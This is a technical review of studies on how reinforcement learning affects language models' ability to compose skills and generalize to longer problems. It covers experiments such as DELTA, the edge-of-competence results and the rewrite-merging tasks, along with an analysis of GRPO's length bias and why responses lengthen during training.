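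For example, with perfect coverage and a 1% error rate, a model fails at most 20% of 20-step sequences. But if one situation accounts for 10% of the steps in the sequences and only 1% of the practice problems, C is at least 200 and the limit is at least 200%, which guarantees nothing. If a situation never occurs in the practice problems, there is no limit. This happens in Yuan's task when a function in the middle of a chain receives a 40-character string. Conversely, a model that usually gets whole sequences right must usually get their first steps right, so success on composed problems guarantees some success on separate ones.

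He and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on step-by-step solutions written by a program. Supervised fine-tuning worked well at the trained lengths but much worse on longer sequences, where reinforcement learning did better. In a small test of software tool use, training on requests that needed one call also generalized poorly to requests that needed several. Those calls were made in parallel, however, so the test gives little evidence about long chains in which each step depends on the last.

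### Combinations that training never rewarded

An earlier study, *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), found that reinforcement learning did little for composition. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two mathematical skills separately and then tested the model on problems that need both. Training often greatly improved the separate skills. For example, accuracy on geometry problems about rotating polygons rose by almost 70 percentage points from 13%. But accuracy on the combined problems usually rose by about 6 points or less. Training on the greatest common divisors of whole numbers and on the roots of polynomials did not improve accuracy at finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

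Yuan and colleagues reply that this training never rewarded the model for combining skills. Their experiment supports this, since reinforcement learning on single functions failed in the same way. Later results from He and colleagues also support it. But the reply does not show that rewarding combinations would have fixed the problem. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose problems that a model cannot solve by applying one skill and then the other. Finding the common divisor of two polynomials requires an idea that neither practice task contains. By contrast, Yuan's model only had to pass a string from one function to the next.

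Some of the individual skills also remained weak. Accuracy on a pattern-matching task rose from 6% to only 22%, so the model would probably have failed problems that depended on it anyway. Accuracy on combined problems did improve for two of the skill pairs, by 7.5 and 15 points. Replacing one skill in these pairs with a similar one reduced the gains, and replacing both often removed them.

The same study tested harder problems of a single type. Training on the two lowest difficulty levels raised accuracy on Zebra logic puzzles one level higher by 53 points, from about 30%. The corresponding gain in geometry was 8 points. For greatest common divisors, where difficulty depends on the size of the answer, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% even after training on levels 1 to 4.

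A follow-up study, *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), found that a model can get better at combining skills without being rewarded for combining them. It introduced DELTA, a set of programming problems, some of which require programs that simulate balls bouncing inside a container. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on six features separately, including moving containers, gravity and multiple balls. The model then solved 60–70% of problems that combined features, such as gravity in a moving container, up from almost none before training.

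This contradicts the view that a model must always practice combinations. The researchers' explanation is that a program for two features can often merge the code for each, whereas the *OMEGA* problems require a new line of reasoning. Every training problem also rewarded the model for making several parts work together, since even a program with one special feature has to track the ball, detect collisions and calculate the rebound.

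The trained model's accuracy fell on harder versions of the same simulations. It solved 70–85% of problems at the difficulty used in training, 50–75% one level higher, 15–50% two levels higher, and less than 10% at the hardest level.

### Problems the starting model never solves

The other part of DELTA deals with problems that the starting model never solves, so reinforcement learning has no successes to reward. The researchers adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the game and wrote their own puzzles, so the model could not have seen either in pre-training. In the puzzle family they studied most closely, a program must accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colors.

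Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, which puts its average success rate below about 0.03%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only fully correct programs made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, with almost no programs fully correct, but it gave the model a starting point. When they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

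Small improvements in each part of a program can compound, so the sudden rise does not by itself mean that the model discovered a new method at that moment. Still, the model went from no successes in thousands of attempts to solving every test puzzle, in a language it had never seen before the experiment. This is among the better evidence that reinforcement learning can build a usable procedure, even if its parts came from pre-training.

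Partial credit did not work on every family. On a harder one, the model passed somewhat more test cases but never wrote a fully correct program. Practice on related puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if those puzzles needed methods similar to the main family's. Puzzles about matching color patterns prepared the model for the main family, while puzzles of similar difficulty that treated the colors as binary numbers did not. The successful experiment trained and tested the model on puzzles from the same family, so it is evidence that the model can build a new skill, but not that the skill extends to greater lengths.

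## Experiments that control what the model knew before reinforcement learning

Yuan and colleagues did not control how much nested code Llama saw in pre-training, so it is hard to tell how much of the skill at composition they found came from reinforcement learning. Three other studies control earlier training more closely. Krishnamurthy and colleagues chose which methods their model learned in supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues pre-trained small models from scratch, as did Abdulsalam and colleagues.

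| Study | Lengths before reinforcement learning | Lengths in reinforcement learning | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | 2–5 steps (supervised fine-tuning) | 6–9 steps | 9 steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2–10 operations (pre-training) | One of four ranges, from 7–10 to 17–20 operations | 20 operations |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues | Chains of 5–50 rewrites (pre-training) | Problems up to two rewrites too long for the token budget | Problems four rewrites too long |

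Zhang's and Abdulsalam's studies also tested problems longer than any in reinforcement learning, but Krishnamurthy's did not.

### Two directions for the same arithmetic

Krishnamurthy and colleagues used the numbers 0 to 10, which wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 2. Every problem assigns new symbols to the numbers. In an evaluation problem, the model applies a list of operations to a given number. In an inversion problem, it gets the result and has to find the starting number.

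In one inversion problem, e8 stands for 3, e4 for 1 and e7 for 10. Adding e8 and then e4 to an unknown number gives e8. The model can work backwards from the result, calculating 3 − 1 = 2 and then 2 − 3 = 10 (mod 11), so the answer is e7. It can also work forwards by solving x + 3 + 1 = 3. Working backwards is easier because every step uses a known number. For evaluation problems, working forwards is easier for the same reason.

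The researchers fine-tuned three versions of the model on 2,048 solved problems of 2–5 steps. One version saw only forward solutions, another only backward solutions, and the third a mixture. Each solved about 80% of new problems at these lengths. The forward model was nearly perfect on evaluation problems but solved only 60–65% of inversion problems. The backward model had the opposite pattern, and the mixed model picked a direction at random.

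The next table gives their accuracy on problems of 6–9 steps.

| Solutions in supervised data | Further training | Inversion | Evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | None | 38.9% | 11.9% | 24.5% |
| Backward | Reinforcement learning, 2–5 steps | 25.6% | 10.1% | 18.4% |
| Backward | Reinforcement learning, 6–9 steps | 96.0% | 11.6% | 50.8% |
| Forward | None | 10.7% | 97.1% | 57.0% |
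| Forward | Reinforcement learning, 2–5 steps | 9.3% | 91.7% | 48.0% |
| Forward | Reinforcement learning, 6–9 steps | 11.0% | 99.3% | 58.3% |
| Mixed | None | 27.1% | 64.3% | 47.0% |
| Mixed | Reinforcement learning, 2–5 steps | 32.2% | 91.5% | 60.0% |
| Mixed | Reinforcement learning, 6–9 steps | 94.1% | 97.1% | 95.7% |

Reinforcement learning on problems of 6–9 steps left the two single-direction models at about 50% and 60%, because they never improved on the type of problem that didn't suit their method. The mixed model learned to work forwards on evaluation problems and backwards on inversion problems in only about 40 training steps. Reinforcement learning was clearly selecting between methods here, since the model had already learned both.

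Routing can also make a method much more common. When the researchers raised the share of evaluation problems in the reinforcement learning data to 75% or 90%, the share of forward solutions rose to match. They suggest that a similar effect may explain why behaviors such as backtracking become more frequent when developers train reasoning models.

The backward model had no second method to select, so its improvement on inversion problems of 6–9 steps, from 39% to 96%, came from strengthening the method it already had. Before reinforcement learning, it could solve nearly all inversion problems of 2–5 steps. If each step had the same independent chance of error at every length, a model that solved 39% of the longer problems would solve only about 65% of the shorter ones, so its steps must have become less reliable as problems got longer. Reinforcement learning on the longer problems fixed this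 decline in reliability, while practice on problems of 2–5 steps made it worse.

The forward model barely had this problem. After supervised fine-tuning on problems with 2–5 steps, it solved 97% of evaluation problems with 6–9 steps, so it generalized to longer problems without any reinforcement learning. Backward solutions may generalize less well because the model has to read the list of operations in reverse order and undo each one.

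Routing and strengthening seem to have contributed about equally to the mixed model's improvement, based on the table in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' paper, although they describe routing as the main cause. If the mixed model had routed every problem perfectly but used each method only as well as the single-direction models did after supervised fine-tuning, it would have solved about 70% of the problems, so routing would account for about half of the rise from 47% to 96%.

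A model can plateau near 50% for reasons other than lacking a method. The mixed model had seen both directions, but with a learning rate five times higher, it also finished between 51% and 54% in three of four settings.

The researchers also ran reinforcement learning on problems of 6–15 steps, and the mixed model became nearly perfect on those too. This shows that training can strengthen the two methods at 15 steps, but the experiment does not test problems longer than those used in reinforcement learning.

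### Training just past the pre-trained range

Zhang and colleagues used word problems that a program generates from a graph of quantities, so they could set the exact number of operations. In one example, the model must find how many public high schools Evervale City has. It first finds that Westhaven City has 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 schools. Evervale has twice that number of medical schools (16), two more elementary schools than high schools, and 22 schools in total. If x is the number of high schools, then x + (x + 2) + 16 = 22, so x = 2.

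They pre-trained a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of such problems and their solutions. Half the problems had 8–10 operations and the rest had fewer. They counted an answer as correct only if every required intermediate quantity had the right value and came from the right earlier quantities, which makes lucky guesses very unlikely to count.

With 128 samples per problem, the pre-trained model could solve nearly all problems of 2–10 operations, some of 11–14 and almost none of 15–20. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges of operation counts. Whichever range they used, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems of 2–10 operations, so on these problems it only made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

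Reinforcement learning on problems with 11–14 operations raised pass@128 both on problems of that length and on problems with 15–20 operations, which were longer than any in pre-training or reinforcement learning. The largest gain was 42%. Training on 7–10 operations did little because the model could already solve these problems, and training on 17–20 did little because it almost never solved them. The researchers call the useful range in between the model's "edge of competence".

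They suggest choosing training problems that the model usually fails on its first attempt but sometimes solves when given many attempts. As the model improves, harder problems move into this range, so developers should retest the model periodically.

Yuan and colleagues made a similar point about Yue's study. Familiar mathematics benchmarks are like the problems with 2–10 operations, while chains of string functions are more like the problems with 11–14 operations.

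The gain on 15–20 operations is real length generalization, but reinforcement learning probably strengthened a skill the model already had rather than constructing a new one. The model already solved problems by defining one quantity after another, and the same method works on longer problems. Its steps seem to have become less reliable past ten operations. If they had been equally reliable at every length, a model that solved 99% of ten-operation problems within 128 samples would also have solved about 35% of 17-operation problems within 128 samples. In a related test, rewarding the model only when every step was correct raised pass@1 on 15–20 operations by 4–5%, which also suggests that unreliable steps limited the model.

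#### How much pre-training should cover

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the reinforcement learning data at 11–14 operations and varied how many hard problems the model saw in pre-training. Models that saw more hard problems performed better after reinforcement learning but gained less from it. Reinforcement learning helped most when about 20% of the pre-training problems came from the hardest range, raising pass@128 on problems with 15–20 operations by more than 22 percentage points.

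Models that had learned to solve long problems in one setting needed very little pre-training in another before reinforcement learning could teach them to solve long problems there too. The researchers pre-trained models on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as a zoo, and only two-operation problems in another, such as a school. Reinforcement learning then used problems of all lengths in both settings. It failed in the second setting when the two-operation problems made up 0.1% or less of pre-training. When they made up 1%, the models learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations there. They probably reused what they had learned about long problems in the first setting, although their correct solutions to the harder problems often had a different structure from the solutions they had seen in that setting.

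Next-token training on worked solutions to the same 11–14-operation problems can provide some of the same gains as reinforcement learning. With total compute held equal, mostly next-token training followed by a little reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11–14 operations. Using a larger share of the compute for reinforcement learning gave better results on problems with 15–20. Next-token training can therefore prepare a model for a new length, but reinforcement learning seems to help more with problems beyond that length.

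### Why slightly harder problems help most

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain the edge of competence mathematically in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. They study a one-layer transformer that can already apply a single action to a value. The transformer has to learn to apply a list of L actions in order, and gets a reward only if the final value is correct.

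Let Δ be roughly the probability that the model carries out a step correctly. Apart from lucky guesses, it solves the whole problem with probability Δᴸ. Under the paper's assumptions, the strength of the training signal is proportional to

Δᴸ(1 − Δ).

The first factor is small when the model almost never succeeds, and the second when it has almost nothing left to learn. The signal is strongest at Δ = L/(L + 1), where the model solves about 40% of five-step problems and about 37% of very long ones.

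At Δ = 0.5, the expression is about 0.016 for a five-step problem but only about 10⁻¹⁴ for a 45-step problem. Training on 45-step problems alone would therefore make no progress. Training on five-step problems can raise Δ to 0.9, where the expression for a 15-step problem is about 0.02. Training on 15-step problems can then raise Δ further, until the model starts to learn from 45-step problems.

This progression can happen without anyone arranging the problems in order. In a small experiment, Huang and colleagues mixed lists of 5, 15 and 45 actions, and the model learned each length in turn. When they mixed only lists of 5 and 35, it never learned the longer ones.

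They found a similar pattern when they used GRPO to teach language models to multiply. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 training steps on numbers of three or four digits, but stayed at zero for 1,000 steps when it trained only on five-digit numbers. Training mixtures with small gaps between lengths, such as every length from three to nine digits, let the models progress from one length to the next. With larger gaps, such as three, six and nine digits, accuracy on the longest numbers stayed at zero. A larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, learned from four-, five- or six-digit numbers alone and generalized to up to nine digits.

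Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem in the theory because it corrects every step, whether or not the model can reach a correct final answer. The theory also assumes that long problems differ from short ones only in length. In practice, a harder problem may need a fact or skill that practice on easier ones can't teach.

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) proves a related result for tasks in which any part of a long problem is a valid short problem. A model that completes a five-step part correctly half the time would complete a 40-step problem about once in 256 attempts, so training on whole problems would rarely produce a success. The paper's method trains on the short parts and builds up from them, so the amount of training it needs depends on how often the model succeeds at the short length.

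### Merging steps to fit a token budget

Abdulsalam and colleagues invented a language of 20 letters with rules for replacing a letter with a longer string. For example, a can become qs, q can become nd, and s can become iq. The rules also work in reverse. The researchers pre-trained a small transformer on random chains of replacements in both directions, using one rule at a time.

In reinforcement learning, the model starts with a long string and has to reduce it to the single letter it came from. For example, it can reduce ndiq by replacing nd with q to get qiq, then iq with s to get qs, and finally qs with a. It writes out the whole string before and after each step, which uses many tokens.

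The model cannot solve the hard problems within the 256-token limit by applying one rule at a time, so it has to merge steps. It might turn ndiq directly into qs by making two independent replacements at once, or turn qiq directly into a by merging two consecutive ones. Neither kind of merged step appeared in pre-training.

The researchers tested the pre-trained model on 16 problems at each of five levels.

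| Level | Single-rule steps beyond the budget | Share of reinforcement learning data | Pre-trained model, pass@64 | Pre-trained model, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 20% | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 2 | 20% | 0% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 3 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | None | 0% | 0% |

After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 samples, although its training stopped at level 3. The pre-trained model had failed more than 32,000 times in a row on these two levels.

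The pre-trained model's zero scores do not by themselves show that reinforcement learning constructed anything. The token budget is too small for ordinary one-rule solutions, and with more tokens the pre-trained model might have solved some of the same problems. The chains in pre-training had up to 50 steps, so the number of replacements may not have been new either. The merged steps, which the researchers could check against the rules of the language, are better evidence of construction.

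At first, the model mostly got better at single replacements. Merged consecutive steps began to increase after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single replacements by about iteration 12,500. Merged independent steps became common later. By the end of training, the model had already used most of its consecutive merges at an earlier checkpoint, so it had learned reusable shortcuts rather than getting lucky on individual problems.

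These shortcuts had precursors in the pre-trained model, which occasionally solved problems at levels 2 and 3. It could not have done so within the budget without some kind of shortcut, valid or invalid. Although one could therefore say that reinforcement learning selected rare accidents, it also gave the model a reliable way to combine them into solutions, which the model had lacked before. That fits the definition of construction, even though the parts came from pre-training.

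#### Why rejection fine-tuning fell behind

Rejection fine-tuning improved faster than GRPO at first, then leveled off. It also produced merged steps, but many broke the rules of the language. The reward depended on the final letter and the format of the answer, so a response with an invalid step could still receive a reward.

The researchers worked out how GRPO can discourage such steps. Suppose n of the G answers to a problem succeed. If a certain kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, GRPO makes it more or less likely according to the sign of

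k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

For example, suppose two of four answers succeed, and an invalid step appears in one success and both failures. The share of successes containing the step minus the share of failures containing it is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the step less likely. Rejection fine-tuning would make it more likely. With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would initially push the model in the same direction, which helps explain why rejection fine-tuning does so well early on.

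#### The chains that pre-training had to contain

The merged steps appeared only when pre-training contained enough consecutive reductions (replacements that shorten the string). Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how strongly the random chains favored reductions, and models that saw few reductions never reliably learned to merge steps. A control model that saw the same total share of reductions as a more successful model, but more spread out, also did badly.

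Knowing each rule was therefore not enough. The model also needed practice at applying one reduction after another before reinforcement learning could compress them.

#### Logic circuits in a larger model

A small model with a fixed set of letters might memorize useful strings. To test this, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a pre-trained language model, to simplify logic circuits. An XOR gate outputs true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so B XOR B is always false, and A XOR (B XOR B) equals A. A single-gate solution removes the inner gate and then the outer one, while a merged step removes both at once.

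The researchers replaced the gates' names with arbitrary symbols and taught the model the symbols' meanings through supervised fine-tuning on single-gate steps only. They then ran GRPO with a 128-token limit and tested the model on 40 circuits at each difficulty level.

After supervised fine-tuning, the model solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fit the budget, but it rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 samples. After GRPO, it was tested on 40 circuits at each of the four harder levels and solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 samples. Each success used at least one merged step, and an automatic check found all the steps valid.

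| Simplification, where X and Y can be any expression | Needed during reinforcement learning | Correct uses in tests |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) becomes X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) becomes X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X becomes X | No | 0 of 11 |

The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model had learned general operations rather than particular strings. It also transferred what it had learned to a third simplification that was never needed in training. All three simplifications drop a part of the expression that is always true or always false. A fourth requires a different idea, and the model never used it.

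This is good evidence of construction in a full-sized language model, but it is less clean than the evidence from the small one because Qwen3-4B had almost certainly seen Boolean algebra in pre-training. It may have drawn on that knowledge once it learned what the symbols meant. The results at the two hardest levels, 15% and 10%, also show that merging several steps remained difficult.

### Why two studies disagree about composition

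Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning can teach composition, by linking short arithmetic problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. For example, if 5x = 5, then x = 1, and if y + x = 1, the final answer is y = 0.

Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts greatly improved accuracy when the supervised data included two-part problems. Without two-part problems in that data, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the parts separately. By the definitions used here, the successful case is strengthening, because the model had already learned to link two parts.

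The researchers say this is "in tension" with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose supervised data contained no compositions. But the two experiments started reinforcement learning at different lengths. Yuan's training included pairs of functions, the shortest possible combinations, and the tests used longer chains. Krishnamurthy's training started with problems of at least three parts, and the tests covered the same range of lengths. Without two-part problems in either stage of training, Krishnamurthy's model may have succeeded too rarely to learn anything, as the theory of Huang and colleagues would predict.

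Pre-training may also have helped Yuan's model more, since Llama-3.1-8B is much larger than the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the arithmetic experiment. Abdulsalam and colleagues similarly object that it is hard to separate new composition from patterns a large pre-trained model already knew. Their experiment suggests that a model needs some earlier practice at linking steps.

Size alone does not explain the difference. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family as Krishnamurthy's to answer questions from memorized facts and, separately, from facts in the prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to combine the two skills, for example by reading in the prompt who a newspaper's chief editor is and recalling the occupation of that person's business partner.

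This supports Yuan's side less than it first appears to, because the model could already answer 24–35% of the combined questions before reinforcement learning and so had plenty of successes to learn from. The separate skills also included chains of two to five facts, so the model had practiced linking facts and only had to learn to take them from two sources. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked well only when the model had learned both skills first.

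Ma and Anand (2026) report contrary evidence in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*. They trained several models to write programs, including the same Llama model that Yuan used. The models learned to compose operations from a handful of supervised examples that allowed no shortcuts, but not from ten times as many examples that allowed them. Reinforcement learning preserved this ability but did not extend it to deeper compositions. The quality of the examples may therefore matter as much as whether they include composition.

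The length of training could matter too. Krishnamurthy's reinforcement learning lasted 500–1,000 steps, whereas merged steps in the letter experiment began to increase only after about 5,000 iterations. The models and tasks are too different to compare these numbers directly, but a longer run might have given Krishnamurthy a different result.

The starting length seems the most likely explanation. Researchers could easily test this by repeating the arithmetic experiment with two-part problems left out of the supervised data but included in reinforcement learning. If the model then learned to solve chains of three to five parts, that would mean reinforcement learning doesn't need supervised examples of composition, only problems short enough for the model to solve occasionally.

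## Why responses lengthen during reinforcement learning

Researchers choose how long the problems in an experiment are, but the model determines how much it writes in reply. In many reinforcement learning runs, responses become much longer even though the reward does not depend on length. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from its base model with GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning.

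*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands over 10,400 training steps, while its single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags.

DeepSeek interprets the growth in response length as the model learning to solve problems by thinking for longer. Other researchers have since found causes less related to better reasoning, and several of these causes can operate in the same training run.

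### Extra steps that help

Responses may lengthen because hard problems take more steps, and a longer response has room for more of them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's progress on MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, fits this explanation. Accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90–95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

More direct evidence came when DeepSeek doubled the token budget at step 8,200, and both response length and accuracy jumped. The old limit must have been cutting some responses off, so at least some of the extra length was useful, if only because it let the model finish.

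However, longer responses to the same problem are usually worse. *Re²* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sampled 128 responses per problem from two models and found that longer responses were less often correct, both overall and on individual problems.

The extra tokens in wrong responses did not necessarily cause the mistakes, because a model that starts badly may write more as it tries to recover. Wang and colleagues cut wrong responses short and had the model continue from what remained. For most of these responses, continuing from just the first 20% made success much less likely than starting afresh. Allowing more steps can still help a model overall, even if its longest attempts at a given problem are the least likely to be right.

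### Long solutions that succeed more often

Reinforcement learning can also lengthen responses by selecting a longer method that the model can already use. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this with parity, the even-or-odd task that Anil and colleagues used. Their pre-training data mixes short solutions that give only the answer with long ones that give the running parity after every bit, such as odd, odd, even, odd for 1011.

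With 50 bits, small transformers learned the long solutions but could not learn to compute the answer in one step, so their short answers were guesses that were right half the time. They wrote long solutions about as often as these appeared in the data, so when 25% of the examples were long, their samples were correct 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5% of the time.

A model that always takes its most likely next token, however, writes only short answers unless more than a third of the examples were long. This threshold comes from the point after the first token, where the model either stops or continues. A long solution always begins with the parity of the first bit alone, and a short answer matches that token half the time. If p is the share of long solutions, continuing after that token has weight p and stopping has weight (1 − p)/2, so continuing is more likely only if p is above 1/3.

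Reinforcement learning raises p. Suppose training keeps only the correct responses, as rejection fine-tuning does. All the long solutions survive but only half the short ones, so the share of long solutions changes from p to

p / [p + (1 − p)/2] = 2p / (1 + p).

Each round of reinforcement learning doubles the odds of a long solution. If 25% of solutions are long, one round raises the share to 40%, which is past the threshold. A share of 1% passes it after six rounds. In the experiments, response length rose from 1 token to 50 and accuracy rose from chance to 100% very early in reinforcement learning. With pre-training alone, accuracy was still at chance after more than ten million examples.

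This is selection, much like the routing between forward and backward arithmetic in the previous section. The extra tokens are also useful, because the model can solve the problem only one bit at a time. But when the researchers began reinforcement learning too early in pre-training, responses sometimes lengthened even though the model never learned to solve the task.

Tsilivis and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models from scratch to multiply five-digit numbers. During reinforcement learning, accuracy when choosing the most likely token at each step rose from about zero to about 100%. In some runs, though, the model already gave correct answers in some samples before reinforcement learning, at a rate close to the share of long solutions in its training data. If that rate is 25%, ten samples will include at least one correct answer 94% of the time. With seven-digit numbers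 and only 10% long solutions, the models never learned the long method in pre-training, and reinforcement learning failed.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on grade-school word problems, with written reasoning in only 5% of the examples. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned with reasoning in every example. Accuracy and response length then kept rising, and the solutions began to look different from those in the fine-tuning data. The researchers think the model was by then drawing on its pre-training.

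### Reflection in base models

In ordinary mathematics, much of the extra length comes from the model checking its work, reconsidering and trying other approaches. DeepSeek tracked ten words associated with reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and their frequency rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1* includes an example of what it calls an "aha moment", in which the model interrupts its own algebra to start again.

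Reinforcement learning made reflection more frequent, but the base model already showed some of it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 MATH problems and found a fair number of responses with phrases such as "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". They also found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses with reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without it.

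Other base models behave similarly. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-32B already used words for checking and correcting its work before reinforcement learning. Its responses, initially about 500 tokens long, grew during training, and its AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 2% to 37%. Chen and colleagues believe that the base model could already perform these actions and that training taught it to combine them into a coherent process. If so, training partly constructed this process, but word counts cannot confirm that, since a model can write "wait" without changing its reasoning.

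Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, found no sudden "aha moment" when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the kind of liar-and-truth-teller puzzles that Qi and colleagues used. The model showed some reflection by step 10, and words related to reflection gradually became more common. Responses containing "verify" earned higher rewards on average than those without it, but responses containing "recheck" earned lower ones, perhaps because the model wrote "recheck" when it was unsure.

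Researchers can also deliberately reward such behavior. Wang and colleagues trained models to abandon unpromising solutions and start again, which the models did only 0.5% of the time before this training. They rewarded a restart according to the estimated chance of success from the beginning, and the rate rose to more than 30%.

### GRPO's length bias

The way GRPO turns rewards into updates can lengthen responses too. For each question, the model writes G responses. If response i earns reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

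Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training then adjusts the model to increase

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min[ rᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ].

The training program minimizes the loss, −J. |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, and rᵢₜ is the probability of its t-th token under the updated model divided by the probability under the model that generated it. Clipping this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε limits how much a single update can change the model. Many versions also subtract from J a penalty for diverging from a reference model.

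The bias comes from dividing by |oᵢ|, the response's length in tokens. Suppose two wrong answers, one with 1,000 tokens and the other with 4,000, both have an advantage of −1. The penalty per token is 0.001 for the shorter answer and 0.00025 for the longer one. Training discourages the longer answer's tokens a quarter as strongly, so long wrong answers tend to become more common relative to short ones.

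The effect is reversed for correct answers, where tokens in a short answer get a larger boost than those in a long one, which favors brevity. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that GRPO tends to shorten responses if it trains only on correct answers and lengthen them if it trains only on wrong ones. *RL in Name Only* (2025) reports that repeated supervised fine-tuning similarly produced longer outputs when it used both wrong and correct answers than when it used only correct ones.

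Liu and colleagues proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It removes the division by response length, so every token of a wrong answer gets the same penalty however long the answer is. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. If one answer in sixteen is correct, the standard deviation is about 0.24, compared with 0.5 if half are correct, so GRPO's division gives the harder question about twice the weight of the other.

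"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems. At first, responses lengthened under both methods as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's responses kept growing but Dr. GRPO's did not. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its reasoning performance did not drop.

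Because responses also lengthened under Dr. GRPO, the bias can explain only part of the growth. The comparison also changes both divisions at once, so it does not isolate the effect of dividing by length. The bias can also make a model appear to be learning to reason at length. In a second experiment, a small Llama model with extra pre-training on mathematics became more accurate and wrote longer responses when trained with GRPO, but Dr. GRPO largely prevented the growth in length.

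*What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from November 2026, still recommends the correction when responses get longer but accuracy does not improve.

#### Other training formulas

This bias may not have affected DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because the GRPO formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a whole and does not divide by its length. DeepSeek suggests that PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method, may keep responses short. PPO usually reduces the reward at every token by a penalty for drifting from the reference model, so the total penalty grows with the length of the response. GRPO avoids this pressure by applying the penalty outside the reward.

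The bias from dividing by response length could also contribute to growth in length under PPO. PPO's formula doesn't include this division, but Liu and colleagues checked five open-source PPO implementations and found that all of them did.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, agree that wrong answers push a model towards longer responses, but they dispute Liu's explanation. They point out that a longer response has a larger number to divide by but also more token terms to add up, so both wrong answers in the example above carry the same total penalty of 1. They argue instead that the penalty on a wrong answer makes the end marker less likely, so the model tends to keep writing. This explanation is also incomplete, because the same penalty lowers the probability of every other token in the answer.

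Their PPO experiment is more convincing. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response got the same reward of −0.5. As responses became longer, the loss fell. Training could not have been selecting better reasoning, because no response succeeded. By their analysis, the average loss on a failed response of length T is roughly proportional to 1/T under common PPO settings, so a model can reduce that loss by writing more without getting closer to the answer.

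Most training runs include problems that the model sometimes solves, so this experiment shows what the formula can do but doesn't measure how much it usually contributes. GRPO would behave differently on these four problems because when all the rewards in a group are equal, every response has an advantage of zero.

### Growth on problems the model always solves

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, collected problems that a model solved in every sample at the start of GRPO training. Because the samples earned equal rewards, these problems gave the model no signal to change its answers, yet its responses to them grew longer during training. This also happened on problems outside the training set, and when the researchers used supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO.

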